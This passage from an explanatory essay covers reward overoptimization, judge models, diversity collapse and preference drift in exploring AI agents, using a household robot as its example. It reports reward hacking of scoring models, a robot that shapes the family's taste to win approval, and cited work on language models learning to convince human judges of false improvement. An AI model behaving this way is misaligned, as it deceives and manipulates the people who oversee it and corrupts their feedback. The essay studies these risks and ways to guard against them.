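where α measures the benefit of a little selection, β measures how quickly the benefit disappears, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's usual ones. For the best of n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and returns to its starting point at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000. Larger preference models and more data both gave better results, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped.

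Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on d². They proved bounds of roughly this form for a simplified case, then tested the effect of M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The square root of ln M fitted well, though ln M itself fitted almost as well. Taken literally, the rule means that going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only 41%.

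The rule also suggests stopping the search at K = ln M, because searching further brings no more gain and may do harm. Since K grows roughly as ln n, the number of candidates should grow no faster than the number of comparisons. For example, a family that has answered 500 questions should be wary of a robot that picks the best of a million tasks.

Choosing the judge with the best test score does not ensure that it stays valid during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to write stories that judge models would prefer. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered at once, but the latter produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one experiment, a writer trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the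 542 of a writer whose judge had no special training.

These ratings came from a larger model in the same family as the judges, trained on Reddit votes. When Raychev and colleagues gave 80 pairs of stories to a different model, it preferred the stories by writers trained against the judges that answered at once in only 42 pairs. The experiment doesn't settle which kind of judge to use, but it is a good reason to test a judge by what an agent does when optimising against it.

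For image generators, there is evidence from human judgements. In *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026), training a generator against one scoring model produced exaggerated highlights, and training against another produced darker images. When people compared 360 samples with those from a different training method, they preferred the aesthetics of the other method's images 67.9% of the time, even though those images scored slightly lower. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that added people nobody had requested and drifted towards an anime style. The danger remains without a separate scoring model, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in systems trained directly on choices.

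### Many proposals, few ideas

One story-writing model in Raychev and colleagues' study began 94% of its stories with the same line when its rating was highest. A judge who sees two stories at a time cannot notice this, because each story may be good by itself. A model of taste that scores an exploring agent's tasks one by one will also miss repetition across them.

Language models may repeat themselves even without such training. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity with a program that places texts with related meanings close together. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media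 page.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to "Write a metaphor about time" will look similar because both are short metaphors about time, even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

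Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of their own models' answers about time mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team had a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also found that asking the models for startling imagery made the models' answers more varied by their measures, but did not clearly increase the number of ideas.

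Comparisons with human research are more informative for an exploring agent. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with agents told to be novel. The ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas, and mathematics was the only field where they were more spread out. They also stayed about 21% closer to the papers the agents started from than later human work did. This comparison is a little unfair, because an agent started from five papers, while a human paper had to cite only one of them.

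Spreading agents across topics makes their proposals more varied but doesn't necessarily improve their taste. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. They scored variety by how little of each proposal's content reappeared in similar proposals. In automated research, one model's proposals scored 12.9%, against 87.5% for the human papers. Assigning topics and letting the agents see one another's work raised the model's score to 63.3%, but the share of human ideas the proposals matched rose only from 2.2% to 2.3%. Human papers matched one another at 10.5%.

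Across the whole study, experts who did not know the source of each idea gave the lowest marks to AI proposals that no human paper resembled. Such proposals could still be original, and the experts may have missed a few good ones, but their low marks make it risky to treat distance from human work as a sign that an idea is interesting.

Agents that mainly read one another's output also risk repeating similar ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The copies kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said stayed close to where it began. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely. None of the 13 remedies tested, including mixing models from different developers, reliably helped. Training the models for diversity made separate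 conversations less alike, but only because each became repetitive nonsense of a different kind.

A robot in a kitchen gets new observations from its surroundings, which these models lacked, so it may not narrow in the same way. But *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports similar problems in teams of language models that write research proposals, which is closer to an exploring agent's work. If the model that proposes tasks and the model that judges them have learned the same habits, the judge may keep approving versions of the same idea because each one still seems good.

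### When people change

A model can also go wrong because the family has changed. Suppose their interest in watching the robot bake bread starts at 10 points and falls by 10% with every loaf, while their interest in the radio stays at 6. After five loaves, bread is down to 5.9 and the robot should switch to the radio, but a model with fixed scores will keep recommending bread. A model may also make the opposite mistake and keep rejecting sourdough as too difficult after the family has learned to make it.

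When the model's accuracy falls, asking people to judge old pairs again will show whether their taste has changed. If they give the same answers as before but disagree with the model about the agent's latest tasks, the agent has probably found errors in the model.

The agent may have caused the change itself. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, warn that people who keep seeing a system's output may come to accept it as normal, so that the system changes their values instead of following them. They present this as a risk and do not test it experimentally. In the household, a robot that bakes bread every day could lead the family to develop a genuine preference for bread.

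This robot seems aligned if alignment means going where people want to go, but it may have become so by changing what they want. Changing people's taste isn't always bad. A teacher who gets a class to love sums of squares does it too, and Hume thought practice made people better judges. But the teacher's pupils can now do something new, and most would not mind learning how she changed their taste. A robot rewarded for approval gets more reward by making people easier to please, whether or not they gain anything.

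It therefore seems fair to call the robot aligned only if the family still prefers bread after properly trying the alternatives, and would accept the robot's influence if they knew about it. The builder needs only people whom this robot has not influenced. Their tastes can still come from other influences, which answers the objection a follower of Bourdieu might raise, that every taste comes from some influence and so there is no untouched taste to protect.

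To test whether the robot changes people's taste, the builder could randomly assign 100 families to get a robot that chooses its own tasks, 100 to get one that spends equal time on bread and radios, and 100 to get no robot. Suppose that after six months 70% of the first group prefer bread, compared with 55% of each of the others. That 15-point difference is about twice its standard error of 7 points, so the robot that chooses its own tasks has probably shifted people's taste. If 70% of the equal-time group also preferred it, it would be more likely that trying both had taught people to like bread.

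Such a trial is slow, and 200 families have to do without the product as designed. It also becomes harder to run as the system spreads. If most mathematicians read papers that the same few models helped choose, a comparison group may no longer exist, so the builder should record people's preferences before release.

### What upkeep costs

The most direct repair is the one that Zhang and colleagues proposed, collecting fresh human labels on the agent's own output. Gao and colleagues estimate that, in reinforcement learning, dividing the same search into k rounds with new labels for each would raise the final true score by

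β × d × ln k

where β now comes from their formula for that kind of training. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen, so the first few rounds are the best value. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also expects diminishing gains. Fresh labels would not remove the loss from ordinary random error. If the same family supplies all of them, the robot will also gradually influence its own judges, so some labels should come from people who have not lived with it.

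Averaging the scores of several judges reduces random error. With four models whose errors are independent, the top-scoring task of the 1,000 in the earlier example, without traps, would have a true value of 29.0 instead of 22.9, and the gap between its score and its true value would shrink from 22.9 to 7.2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends using several models because their disagreement also shows when a score is uncertain. Running four models costs four times as much, and if they share a mistake, they will all approve the toaster. Averaging also lowers the ranking of tasks that only one judge scores highly, so the builder may prefer to send disagreements to a person.

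Limiting the search takes no extra computation, but it misses some real discoveries. In the trap example, a robot that stops at 45 tasks never finds the excellent task it might have found by 5,000. Some builders instead penalise an agent for moving far from its original behaviour, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments this did no better than stopping early. To choose a limit, a builder can ask people to rate the winners from searches of 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks, then set the limit where the ratings level off.

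A model of taste should also carry a date. Zhong and colleagues can move their cutoff forward as new papers appear, so a score always refers to a particular year's research. A builder could mark a model "this family, June 2026" and keep the old versions, which would be useful if later labels turned out to reflect the robot's influence. But scores from different years are hard to compare unless people judge some of the same tasks each time.

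Finally, people can keep a veto. Sheth and colleagues suggest letting a monitor that uses few resources check everything and pass doubtful cases to checkers that use more. A veto slows the agent down, and people can use it well only when they understand what they are judging. The agent may also fool them. Sheth and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models can learn to convince human judges that the models have improved when they have not.

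### Safety and discovery

Sheth and colleagues think these problems are especially hard for open-ended systems. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which an open-ended system always goes on to make something that the observer finds harder to predict. If a larger prediction error means the observer gave the product a lower probability, the system will keep making things that nobody expected. Its builder therefore cannot check in advance whether each one is safe. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a system cannot be fast, novel and safe at once, so a drug-discovery system should run slowly, while one that makes games can take more risks.

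The argument shows that nobody can inspect every product beforehand, but some properties of the products are still predictable. A chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves but knows they will be legal. Similarly, a family can't foresee what the robot will cook, but if the robot has no access to the gas tap, it won't leave the gas on. This kind of limit works less well for ideas, because a chemistry result that looks harmless may be a recipe for poison.

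Sheth and colleagues also consider the objection that too much caution would hold back discovery, particularly while the systems are too weak to do much harm. They answer that rules remove part of the space and leave the rest open, which is true, but the removed part may contain the stepping stones to later discoveries. On Picbreeder, a rule against dull shapes could have removed the crescent and the doughnut that led to the Skull without anyone noticing the loss.

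The size of the loss depends on what the rule forbids. A ban on using the gas tap rules out only discoveries that need gas, while a ban on anything the family finds boring could rule out the early steps toward almost any discovery. This supports Helliwell's approach of setting firm limits on what an agent may do to people while allowing it more freedom in matters of taste. In pure mathematics, a dull conjecture does little harm beyond wasting time. The same is true of a household robot's experiments with forks, as long as it stays away from the toaster.
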